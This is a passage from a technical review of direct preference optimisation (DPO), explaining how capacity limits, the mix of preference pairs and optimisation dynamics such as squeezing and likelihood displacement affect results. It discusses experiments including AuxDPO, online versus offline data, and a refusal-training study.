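We also can't use the sizes of the gains to work out how much of the failure each cause explains. Making both changes raises expected reward by more than the sum of the two separate gains, but it raises reward minus the KL penalty, the objective DPO is meant to maximise, by less than the sum.

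The training loss also doesn't reveal the capacity limit to someone who doesn't know the lowest achievable loss. On a-b pairs, the restricted model reaches a loss of 0.58, the lowest possible with labels this noisy. On all pairs, its loss is 0.65, while a large enough model class could reach 0.51. The swap therefore improves the policy but worsens the fit, which is a sign of limited capacity.

Refreshing the pairs throughout training makes the limit even harder to see. If every pair comes from the current policy, the restricted model settles at $\theta \approx -0.87$, with an expected reward of 1.36 and a score of 1.15 after the KL penalty. No other value of $\theta$ scores noticeably higher, but a larger policy class would raise the score to 1.31.

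### Why the mix of pairs decides the answer

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* gives the general result behind this example. Suppose that pair $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the dataset. Write $p_i$ for the true probability that its first response wins and $q_i(\theta)$ for the probability that the implicit rewards predict. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\big[-p_i \log q_i(\theta) - (1-p_i)\log(1-q_i(\theta))\big] = \sum_i w_i\,H(p_i) + \sum_i w_i\, d\big(p_i \,\|\, q_i(\theta)\big).$$

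Here $H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the label, which measures its noise and doesn't depend on $\theta$. The second term contains the KL divergence $d$ between two coin flips with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, which is zero only when they are equal. Minimising the loss therefore finds the implicit reward function whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by its frequency. Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the policy class can express.

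If that set contains the true reward, every divergence can be zero at once, and the weights don't affect the solution as long as the pairs connect all the responses. If it doesn't, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the weights determine which pairs are fit more closely.

When a developer draws both responses independently from a distribution $\mu$, the weight on a pair is proportional to $\mu(y)\mu(y')$. Switching from offline to on-policy data shifts weight toward pairs of responses that the policy often generates, so a model with limited capacity fits those pairs at the expense of rarer ones. This can help a great deal even if the old pairs already included every response.

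The dependence on fit also arises without the Bradley-Terry formula. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) studies preference learning without assuming a specific formula for turning reward gaps into preferences. It notes that when the policy class is too small, fit to the preferences determines the target, which is not necessarily the policy in the class closest to the optimum. It leaves a full theory of that case to later work.

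More labels of the same kind cannot remove the problem. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds DPO's shortfall when the true reward is not linear in the model's features. One term in the bound shrinks as the number of labels grows, but another, which reflects the distance between the optimal policy and its approximation within the policy class, does not. The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't predict how much a particular model will lose.

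### Lower reward from clean data

The three-response example is a relabelled version of one in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. In the original, all three kinds of pair occur, but a-b pairs greatly outnumber the others. DPO then raises the probability of a, lowers that of the best response c, and produces a policy with a lower expected reward than the starting one. With 50 a-b pairs and five of each of the other two kinds, $\theta$ is 0.40, and the probability of c falls from 33% to 21%.

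The proof assumes unlimited correct labels and exact minimisation of the loss, so neither noise nor a failed optimiser can explain the result. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model cannot end below the starting reward in this way. It can always keep the starting policy, which has a KL penalty of zero, so it changes the policy only if the reward rises by at least as much as the penalty.

The paper also uses the example to argue that global coverage does not guarantee a good result. Its reference policy gives each response a third of the time, which corresponds to a coverage coefficient of 3. That figure is slightly misleading, because sampling pairs from this policy would produce equal counts and avoid the reversal. But in the dataset with counts of 50, 5 and 5, response c fills 10 of the 120 places. The data therefore have a coefficient of 12, so global coverage still holds even though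 DPO makes the policy worse.

This doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' theorem, because a class that always puts b in the middle cannot give the accurate implicit rewards they assume.

### A correction that adds free offsets

The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, enlarges the set of rewards that DPO can fit without enlarging the policy class. It adds an adjustable offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the implicit reward of each response during training and discards the offsets afterwards. Unconstrained offsets could explain all the preferences by themselves and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore requires

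$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)\big] = 0,$$

with the gradient taken at the starting parameters. The idea comes from two-stage RLHF. For a small step away from the reference policy, a part of the reward that satisfies this equation has no effect on the best direction for the parameters. The offsets can absorb that part, which leaves $\theta$ to fit the part that RLHF would use.

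In the three-response example, the constraint requires a and c to have the same offset. If the offset of b is zero, the true rewards then split exactly:

$$(1,\,0,\,2) = -0.5\,(1,\,0,\,-1) + (1.5,\;0,\;1.5).$$

AuxDPO therefore finds $\theta = -0.5$ whether or not the three kinds of pair are balanced. In the paper's simulations, its expected reward was 1.20 with both sets of counts, higher than DPO's in either case.

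AuxDPO relies on an approximation that is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays near its starting point. At $\beta = 1$, the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective is at $\theta \approx -1.00$, with an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO therefore moves in the right direction but only half as far as it should. It also can't replace missing comparisons. With a-b pairs alone, any $\theta$ fits perfectly if the shared offset is $1 - \theta$, so the data no longer determine the policy.

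The language model experiments compare AuxDPO with DPO on Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. They test the models on RewardBench 2, a set of preferred and rejected responses, and MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, after training on either part of the test dataset or UltraFeedback. AuxDPO classified more pairs correctly than DPO in all 12 combinations of model, test and training data. After UltraFeedback training, for example, AuxDPO raised the larger Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 32.4% relative to the starting model, while DPO raised it by 14.3%.

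Tang and colleagues' experiments showed that accuracy at classifying pairs is a poor guide to response quality, but the larger Llama model also generated better answers after AuxDPO. It answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO on UltraFeedback and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When trained on MMLU-Pro itself, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

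If limited capacity explains these gains, they should be largest when few parameters are trainable. An ablation with 20 random seeds varied the share of trainable transformer blocks from 25% to 100% and tested training only the last block or a small adapter. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters but improved little once 75% of the blocks were trainable. AuxDPO had a clear advantage in the settings with the fewest trainable parameters, as the theory predicts.

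However, the offsets may help for another reason. Each training example has its own offset, so the offsets could absorb noisy labels and reduce overfitting. A run with offsets but without the constraint would test this, but the paper does not report one. In theory, the offsets should move away from zero by themselves when the class is too small, but the implementation has to push them away from it, because AuxDPO reduces to DPO when they are zero. The language model experiments also never vary how often each kind of pair occurs, so they don't test the weighted projection directly.

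### Reward models and policies can each be too small

Shi and colleagues extend the comparison to RLHF, where the reward model has its own capacity. They assume unlimited labels and exact optimisation, and judge each method by its expected reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy class contains the optimum | Policy class is too small |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | RLHF and DPO both reach the optimum | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, while DPO and online DPO may not |
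| Reward class is too small | DPO reaches the optimum, while RLHF may not | Any method may win, and online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO |

They expect policies to be too small more often than reward models are. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token according to how the reference model would probably continue from it. This makes the policy's target more complicated even when the reward is simple.

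**Online DPO fails to help.** One example of the top-right case uses the same one-parameter class as above, with $\theta$ between −2 and 2. Responses a and c are each worth 12, and b is worth nothing. The best available policies strongly favour either a or c, because either choice makes b rare. At $\theta = 2$, the policy produces response a 87% of the time and b 12%, for an expected reward of 10.6.

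DPO stays at the starting policy, which has an expected reward of 8. Increasing $\theta$ would fit a's wins over b better, but it would fit c's wins over b worse and break the tie between a and c. On-policy pairs don't change this outcome, because whenever $\theta$ is nonzero, the tied a-c pairs pull it back towards zero more strongly than the other pairs push it away.

Shi and colleagues prove the same result for PILAF, a sampler designed for online DPO that more often draws pairs with large gaps in implicit reward. When the implicit rewards are nearly correct, PILAF makes the gradient of online DPO close to the gradient of the true objective. If the policy class is too small, the implicit rewards never become nearly correct, so this advantage can disappear.

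*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* criticises an earlier form of this example for relying on a degenerate, symmetric reward, and the symmetry does matter. If a is worth 13 instead of 12, DPO on equally frequent pairs reaches an expected reward of only about 8.6, while plain on-policy sampling takes $\theta$ to 2, where the expected reward is 11.5. Online DPO can fail to close the gap, as the theorem states, but this example gives no reason to think that it usually does.

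Online DPO beats both RLHF and offline DPO in the bottom-right case, which has the clearest implications for the data swap. In this case, the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, but neither can express the true reward. RLHF and offline DPO therefore fit the same functions to the same labels and end with the same policy.

In their example, Shi and colleagues set the rewards to 24 for a, 12 for c and zero for b. When all pairs are equally frequent, $\theta$ ends at about 0.76 and the expected reward is 15.8. When the pairs come from the current policy, $\theta$ rises to its limit of 2 and the expected reward rises to 21.0. An unrestricted policy would get almost 24.

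The gain comes from the changing mix of pairs. Any positive $\theta$ wrongly ranks b above c, so b-c pairs limit how large $\theta$ gets. But as the policy produces a more often, b-c pairs become rare in its samples. At $\theta = 2$, a-b pairs are about 55 times as common as b-c pairs. The model still misorders b and c, but this error now has little influence on training. New data therefore improve the model a lot, even though the model class is too small to represent the correct ranking at every stage.

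When the reward class and the policy class differ and both are too small, the method with the larger class doesn't reliably perform better. Shi and colleagues construct examples in which RLHF outperforms DPO despite having a smaller reward class, and others in which it does worse than DPO despite having a larger one.

### Tests with frozen layers

To test these predictions, Shi and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 safety-related answers. They used an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They made a weak policy by freezing the first half of the network's blocks, and a weak reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Each experiment used three random seeds.

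The results went in the predicted directions. RLHF beat online DPO when the reward model was accurate and the policy was weak. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weak, whether the policy was fully trainable or also weak. Shi and colleagues attribute the result with both weak to the reward model being weaker than the policy. When neither was weak, RLHF's advantage grew as they scaled the rewards up from 0.4 to 4, which fits their analysis of how online DPO's gradient departs from the true objective.

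These experiments vary capacity and compare online DPO with RLHF, but testing the effect of switching from offline to online data would also require running offline DPO on the same half-frozen network. If online DPO did much better than offline DPO there, the result would confirm in a language model that new samples can improve a policy without removing its capacity limit.

Freezing blocks changes the policy class, but it can also make optimisation harder, and nobody knows whether even the full network could represent the optimal policy. The "RLHF" arm used a regression loss on pairs of the policy's own responses instead of PPO, for stability. Online DPO used plain on-policy sampling instead of PILAF, though Shi and colleagues say that the two samplers are very similar at the $\beta$ they used. They also acknowledge that their models are small.

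### A shortage of labels can look like a shortage of capacity

A limited number of labels may not be enough to identify the optimal policy, even when the policy class contains it. Shi and colleagues treat this shortage of labels as an implicit form of misspecification and show that it can affect DPO more than reward learning.

Their example has responses of two tokens and a model with $d$ features, of which only $k$ affect the reward of the first token. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, but a policy cannot, because its choice of the first token also depends on what the reference model tends to write next, which can involve all $d$ features. With $n$ labelled pairs, the squared error of DPO's implicit reward is at least of order $d/n$. A reward model that searches for the best set of $k$ features has squared error at most of order $(k \log d)/n$. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, $k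 \log d$ is about 345.

This advantage is hard to get in practice because searching over sets of features usually takes too much computation. For a faster method, Shi and colleagues prove only an upper bound of order $\sqrt{(k \log d)/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which is a million labels in this example. At that size, ignoring constants, the faster method's upper bound is about 0.019 and DPO's lower bound is 0.001, so the theorems don't establish an advantage for the faster method.

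Their experiment gives some practical evidence. They trained GPT-2 Large both as a reward model and with DPO, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labelled for safety or overall quality. As the number of pairs fell, the reward model classified new pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did.

An online run that labels new pairs at every step may improve only because the extra labels give a more precise estimate of the same target.

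### What an improvement still proves about capacity

In every example above, a gain shows that the class contains a better policy than the one first reached, and no more than that.

In particular, it doesn't show that capacity played no part in the failure. In the three-response example, a-b pairs made the restricted policy worse than the starting policy but made the unrestricted policy better. The pairs were harmful only in combination with the restricted policy class, so the harm can't be attributed to the data or the capacity alone.

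Success with another algorithm doesn't rule out a capacity limit either. PPO's success in the safety experiments of Xu, Fu and colleagues shows that their network could express a good policy, but not that it could express the exact optimum. When the policy class lacks that optimum, DPO can be sensitive to the mix of preference pairs, even if the class contains policies that are nearly as good. In the example with rewards of 12, 0 and 12, RLHF reaches 10.6 and DPO stays at 8 within the same class.

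To separate the two factors, researchers have to vary both, training a smaller and a larger set of parameters on the old pairs and on the new ones. Tang and colleagues provide evidence of this type, finding that the online-offline gap persisted in larger policies. If a larger model gains little on either set of pairs, capacity is probably not the main limit, but if it gains a lot on the new pairs, the original improvement had hidden a capacity limit.

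The projection result also suggests a test that needs no new responses. Researchers can train on the same pairs with different weights, as long as every kind of pair keeps some weight. If the class contains the target and labels are plentiful, the final policy should hardly change. A large change suggests that the class is too small, although too few labels, unfinished training or a labeller who does not follow the Bradley-Terry model could also cause one.

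## Optimisation trouble that depends on the data

How well an optimiser works depends on the loss it minimises, and the preference pairs are part of that loss. So even if training succeeds on new pairs with the same optimiser, optimisation may still have failed on the old ones.

A one-parameter example shows how the inference can fail. Suppose raising $\theta$ makes formal answers more likely, the labeller always prefers the more formal answer, and the two answers in each pair differ in formality by $d$. With the IPO loss and $\tau = 0.5$, the target for $\theta d$ is 1, and a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from that target by $1 - 2\eta d^2$. If the old pairs have $d = 3$ and the step size is 0.2, the factor is −2.6, so $\theta$ overshoots further at every step and training diverges. If the new pairs have $d = 1$, the factor is 0.6, and $\theta d$ comes within 1% of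 its target in ten steps. Switching to the new pairs fixes training without changing the optimiser, even though the step size caused the original failure. With a step size of 0.05, training on the old pairs would have converged faster than training on the new pairs did at 0.2.

DPO runs can fail in less obvious ways, which depend on how its gradient treats the rejected response.

### What the DPO gradient does to an improbable response

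Write $m_\theta$ for the implicit reward of $y_w$ minus that of $y_l$. The gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is 1/2 at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, and shrinks as the margin $m_\theta$ grows. The margin depends only on how much the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities has changed since training began, so a rejected response that the model would almost never write gets the same initial weight as one it writes often.

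A language model chooses each token with a softmax, which turns a logit $z_k$ for every possible token into a probability $p_k$. Lowering $\log p_l$ with a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_k = \eta\,p_k \quad (k \ne l).$$

The logit of the rejected token falls furthest when the token is already improbable, and the other logits rise in proportion to their probabilities. For a small step, the effect on any other token is

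$$\Delta \log p_k \approx \eta\,\Big(p_k + p_l - \sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

If $p_l$ is close to zero, a token's probability rises only if it exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2$. This sum is large when the model is confident. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ on four tokens.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 60% | 25% | 14% | 1% |
| Pushing down A | 45% | 36% | 18% | 1.1% |
| Pushing down D | 69% | 20% | 10% | 0.2% |
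| Pushing down D and raising C | 49% | 20% | 31% | 0.3% |

When the step pushes down the common token A, every alternative becomes more likely. When it pushes down the rare token D, A gains nine points. D had only one point, so the rest comes from B and C, which the step did not target. If the developer wanted C, the step has made that answer less likely.

In the last row, the same step also raises $\log p_C$, and the problem disappears because the two updates to the other logits cancel. DPO always includes a preferred response, so this cancellation limits the damage. But it is exact only when both tokens follow the same text. After the two responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens in different contexts, and the update for one no longer cancels the side effects of the update for the other.

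### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the most likely token the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a softmax classifier, a negative update always lowers the probability of the rejected class and raises that of the most probable other class. They also argue that the effect is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the rejected class is less likely. Off-policy pairs meet both conditions, because a fine-tuned model's distribution is peaked for most tokens and responses from another source often contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

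To look for the effect in language models, they trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the original responses, rephrased versions, answers to other questions and random text. During DPO, almost everything they tracked became less probable, including the preferred responses. The lost probability went to the model's most likely tokens. The log-probability of the most likely token, summed over all positions, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. The other responses lost probability faster after longer supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model's distribution more peaked.

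The favourite tokens need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why models sometimes repeat phrases after DPO.

Their account also predicts a benefit from on-policy data. A response sampled from the model consists mostly of tokens to which the model assigns high probability, so pushing it down should resemble pushing down A instead of D. They demonstrated this difference in a simulated classifier with 50 classes but did not track it in a language model, because on-policy responses change throughout training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the theory, explains the better results of on-policy DPO in the same way. Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy sampling to help in other ways too, but they warn that squeezing may have more serious consequences in iterative DPO, where a model that already overuses its most likely phrases generates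 the next round of data.

Their most useful experiment for interpreting a data swap kept the preference pairs fixed. Before DPO, they fine-tuned a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model on both the preferred and the rejected responses, instead of only the preferred ones as usual. This made the rejected responses more probable, so DPO started pushing them down from a higher probability. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the ordinary SFT model, winning about 47% of comparisons. After both models went through four epochs of identical DPO training, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku.

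So the old pairs could produce a better policy from a different starting point. A researcher who had replaced them with on-policy pairs might have seen a similar gain and concluded that the old pairs' coverage was the problem. The experiment doesn't completely isolate squeezing, because the starting model is normally also the reference policy, so changing it changes the training target. The win rates may understate the benefit of the modified recipe, because the comparison left out degenerate responses, which were less common with that recipe.

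*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that pushing down rejected responses does harm mainly once they are extremely improbable, and proposes weakening the gradient only in that case. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, similarly attributes the trouble to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already considers unlikely. It finds that DPO's own weighting often doesn't shrink their gradients enough. Removing the push altogether could do harm, however, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), which separates the two halves of the DPO gradient, suggests that the negative half may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning.

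On-policy sampling doesn't remove the underlying dynamic either. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses updates that lower an error token's probability, $p_l$, rather than its log-probability. These updates have an extra factor of $p_l$, so they hardly affect error tokens that are already rare. But the other tokens still gain in proportion to their current probabilities, which the paper gives as the reason models settle on one line of reasoning and stop exploring alternatives.

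### When the preferred response loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied a second way DPO can go wrong, which does not require improbable responses. They call it likelihood displacement when the preferred responses become less probable on average even though the loss falls. The displacement is benign if the probability shifts to equally good responses and catastrophic if it shifts to much worse ones.

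Some loss of probability is unavoidable. If responses come from the reference policy, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) \le 0,$$

so their average log-probability has to fall as soon as the policy changes. *MaPPO* (2025), which reviews several explanations, recounts an argument from this fact that DPO inevitably makes preferred responses less likely. The equation covers preferred and rejected responses together, though, and the preferred ones could still rise if the rejected ones fell by more. It also can't explain where the probability goes.

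Razin and colleagues therefore reduced the problem to one prompt and two single-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred token and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, repeating this ten times for each pair of tokens. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1% on average, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" became more likely. Models without the initial fine-tuning and models trained with IPO behaved similarly.

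In their geometric explanation, the model represents the prompt as a vector $h$, and the logit of token $z$ is the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector $W_z$. For a single pair, gradient descent moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so each logit changes in proportion to $\langle W_z,\, W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$.

Suppose the token vectors differ along one relevant dimension, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the positive direction. A shift of 2 raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers those of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 4. If the model began with 80% "No", 15% "Never" and 5% "Yes", it ends with 23% "No", 1% "Never" and 77% "Yes". The model now favours "No" over "Never" by a much wider margin, so the DPO loss is lower, but it usually answers "Yes", the opposite of the preferred answer.

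A real model's vectors have thousands of dimensions, so another shift will usually raise "No" and lower both "Never" and "Yes". The loss does not favour that shift, because the pair contains no information about "Yes". The failure comes from the data in that many policies fit the pair, but which one the run reaches depends on the optimiser and on how the model represents the tokens.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

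$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2,$$

and a higher score predicts more displacement. They tested the prediction by running DPO on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, chosen from five points in the ranking by CHES. In every model, subsets with higher scores lost more probability on their preferred responses, and the pairs with the lowest scores gained. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so pairs that look different to a reader can still be similar to the model.

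The analysis assumes a very small learning rate, under which the loss falls steadily. A smaller step size would therefore not prevent the displacement.

More recent papers treat the problem as unsolved. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still lists it as a critical issue for DPO and its variants, and again links it to pairs of similar responses. It argues that these pairs may contain useful information even if they don't suit a loss based on the gap between two responses, and proposes another way to learn from them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of both the preferred response and close paraphrases of it. The paper suggests that this effect could cause displacement over a longer training run.

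### A failure on the model's own responses

Razin and colleagues' largest experiment shows that on-policy pairs can also cause these problems. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. For each prompt in the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench, they sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred to a non-refusal. If both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them.

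DPO on these pairs made both models less safe. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Training them to prefer one refusal to another moved probability away from refusals, much as training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely.

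Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on this subset prevented the decline and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss on all the pairs also prevented the decline, but raised refusals less. They also reversed the usual data swap, replacing the models' own responses with a set written by various other models and labelled by people. With this data, the preferred responses became more probable and the models did not become less safe.

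These pairs were on-policy only at the start, because Razin and colleagues sampled them once before training. A run that refreshed its samples would soon have produced compliant answers, which the judge would have ranked below refusals. The experiment shows that regenerating the pairs once does not prevent the failure, but not whether online training would. The set from other models also had different labels, so the labels, the source of the responses, or both could explain its success.

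The result may also explain part of the safety experiment by Xu, Fu and colleagues, in which deleting pairs of two safe or two unsafe responses made the model much safer. Razin and colleagues found that such pairs tend to have high CHES scores and that training on either kind alone lowers refusal rates. If the same thing happened in the safety experiment, the deletions helped because DPO trains poorly on these pairs, and the original data already covered what the model needed to learn.

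Switching from offline to on-policy data can replace one optimisation problem with another. Another model's responses are more likely to contain tokens that are improbable under the model being trained, and when DPO lowers the probability of those tokens, it also makes other answers less likely. A confident model's own responses avoid this problem but are more likely to resemble each other, which can also make optimisation harder.

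### Ranking accuracy and a diagnosis made on fixed pairs

Chen and colleagues reached a different diagnosis in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, without changing the pairs. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. This is a stricter standard than giving the preferred response a higher implicit reward, which requires only that its probability has risen relative to the rejected one's since training began. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets.

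Perfect accuracy may be impossible because the KL penalty ties the policy to its reference. If a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$ and training reaches the exact optimum, then

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 4,800. The ideal policy then ranks the pair correctly unless the reference policy favoured the worse response by more than this factor. Applying the formula to every pair in a dataset gives an idealised ranking accuracy.

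On the AlpacaFarm validation data, four well-known chat models had ranking accuracies of 40% to 42%, while the median ceiling over a range of $\beta$ was 93% to 99%. Preferred responses are often longer, and longer responses have lower probabilities. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for length, accuracy was 53% or 54% and the ceiling was 73% to 98%.

These gaps reflect more than optimisation failure. The ceiling applies to a model trained to the optimum on the test pairs themselves, but the chat models' developers may have used other data. The ceiling also depends on the recorded votes. Where all the raters agreed, Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ slightly below 1, which still permits an enormous ratio, so having few raters per pair tends to raise the ceiling.

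Their own training runs are better evidence. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and tracked which training pairs changed rank. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs when validation loss was lowest. Accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

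They attribute this to the reference policy's influence on the loss. Let $c = \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x))$ measure how strongly the reference policy favours the wrong response. They prove that the trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x, y_w, y_l) \le -\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

The loss starts at 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with $c = 10$ becomes correctly ranked when its loss reaches 0.31, but a pair with $c = 50$ has to reach 0.0067. Twenty-five extra tokens in the preferred response, at an average log-probability of −2, are enough to produce a $c$ of 50. By the time a pair with $c = 50$ changes rank, the weight $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ in its gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so progress is about 75 times slower.

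Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is badly suited to correcting rankings. Their theorem supports this for a given $c$, but $c$ depends on the pair as well as on the reference policy. Two samples of similar length from the reference policy would probably have a smaller $c$ than two responses from other sources. The training runs all used one fixed dataset, so they don't show whether the problem is the objective itself or its combination with those pairs. Chen and colleagues say their result motivates stronger reference models and iterative or on-policy DPO, but they did not use on-policy pairs in training.

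It's also unclear how much the misrankings matter. If the model would never write either response, correcting their order changes little about its output. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. As the policy moved further from its starting point, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. They propose adding fresh on-policy data when accuracy and win rate start to diverge.

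### Changing the training while keeping the pairs

Researchers who suspect an optimisation problem usually try other hyperparameters, train for longer or change the loss. If one of these changes works on the same preference pairs, it shows that those pairs allowed a better result than the original run achieved, but if none works, the researchers have ruled out only the settings they tried. Even Tang and colleagues' broad sweep of offline settings can't rule out a problem that all those settings share.

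Longer training can show that a run didn't fail just because it stopped too early, but it can also make the policy worse while the loss falls, as Chen and colleagues found.

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) compares DPO's logistic loss with IPO's squared loss by training a 770-million-parameter T5 model on fixed TL;DR pairs, with $\beta$ tuned over three values. Both runs improved quickly for about 2,000 steps. The DPO run then collapsed, and its responses became worse than the starting model's, while the run with squared loss stayed near its peak.

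The two losses differ in curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the policy moves away from the optimum. The logistic loss flattens out as the gap between two responses grows, so it barely constrains how large the gap becomes. By the end of training, the average gap in log-ratios was 73 with the logistic loss and 5 with the squared loss. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, the squared error of the learned reward on the target policy is at most of order

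$$\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{\kappa},$$

where $C$ is a coverage coefficient, $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and $\kappa$ is the curvature. Poor coverage multiplies the harm from a flat loss or an imperfect minimum. Better coverage could therefore have made up for the flat loss, and a researcher who changed only the pairs would have had no reason to suspect the loss at all.

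A new loss may also have a different minimiser, so its success doesn't show that the optimiser caused the original failure. This makes many proposed remedies harder to interpret, including the modified losses in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which aim to stop both the preferred and rejected responses from losing nearly all their probability.

A cleaner test keeps the loss and the pairs fixed and changes only the optimiser. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for squeezing. It finds that updates on rejected responses make errors grow fastest in directions where the loss is sharply curved. Sharpness-aware minimisation computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. The paper argues that this weakens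 squeezing. If so, the standard optimiser contributed to the failure on the old pairs, whether or not it would have succeeded on new ones.

Let $J(A, D)$ be the quality of the policy that optimiser $A$ reaches on pairs $D$. A successful data swap shows that $J(A, D_{\mathrm{new}}) > J(A, D_{\mathrm{old}})$, so $A$ is good enough for the new pairs. To rule out $A$ as a cause of the old result, a researcher would also have to show that no reasonable alternative $A'$ does much better on $D_{\mathrm{old}}$. That requires more runs on the old pairs, tuned as carefully as the online arm was. If a different optimiser closes most of the gap on the old pairs, the developer can keep the existing data and avoid the cost of collecting more.

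## A rival explanation: judging is easier to learn than generating

Replacing offline preference data with on-policy data doesn't always add new human judgements. In many online runs, developers label the new samples with a reward model trained on the same pairs that the offline run uses. It is therefore unclear why training on these samples should work better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They favour the view that judging responses is easier to learn than writing good ones, and that the reward model's labels pass this benefit on to the model being trained. If they are right, switching to on-policy data can succeed even when nothing was missing from the offline pairs.

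### Why relabelled samples add no information

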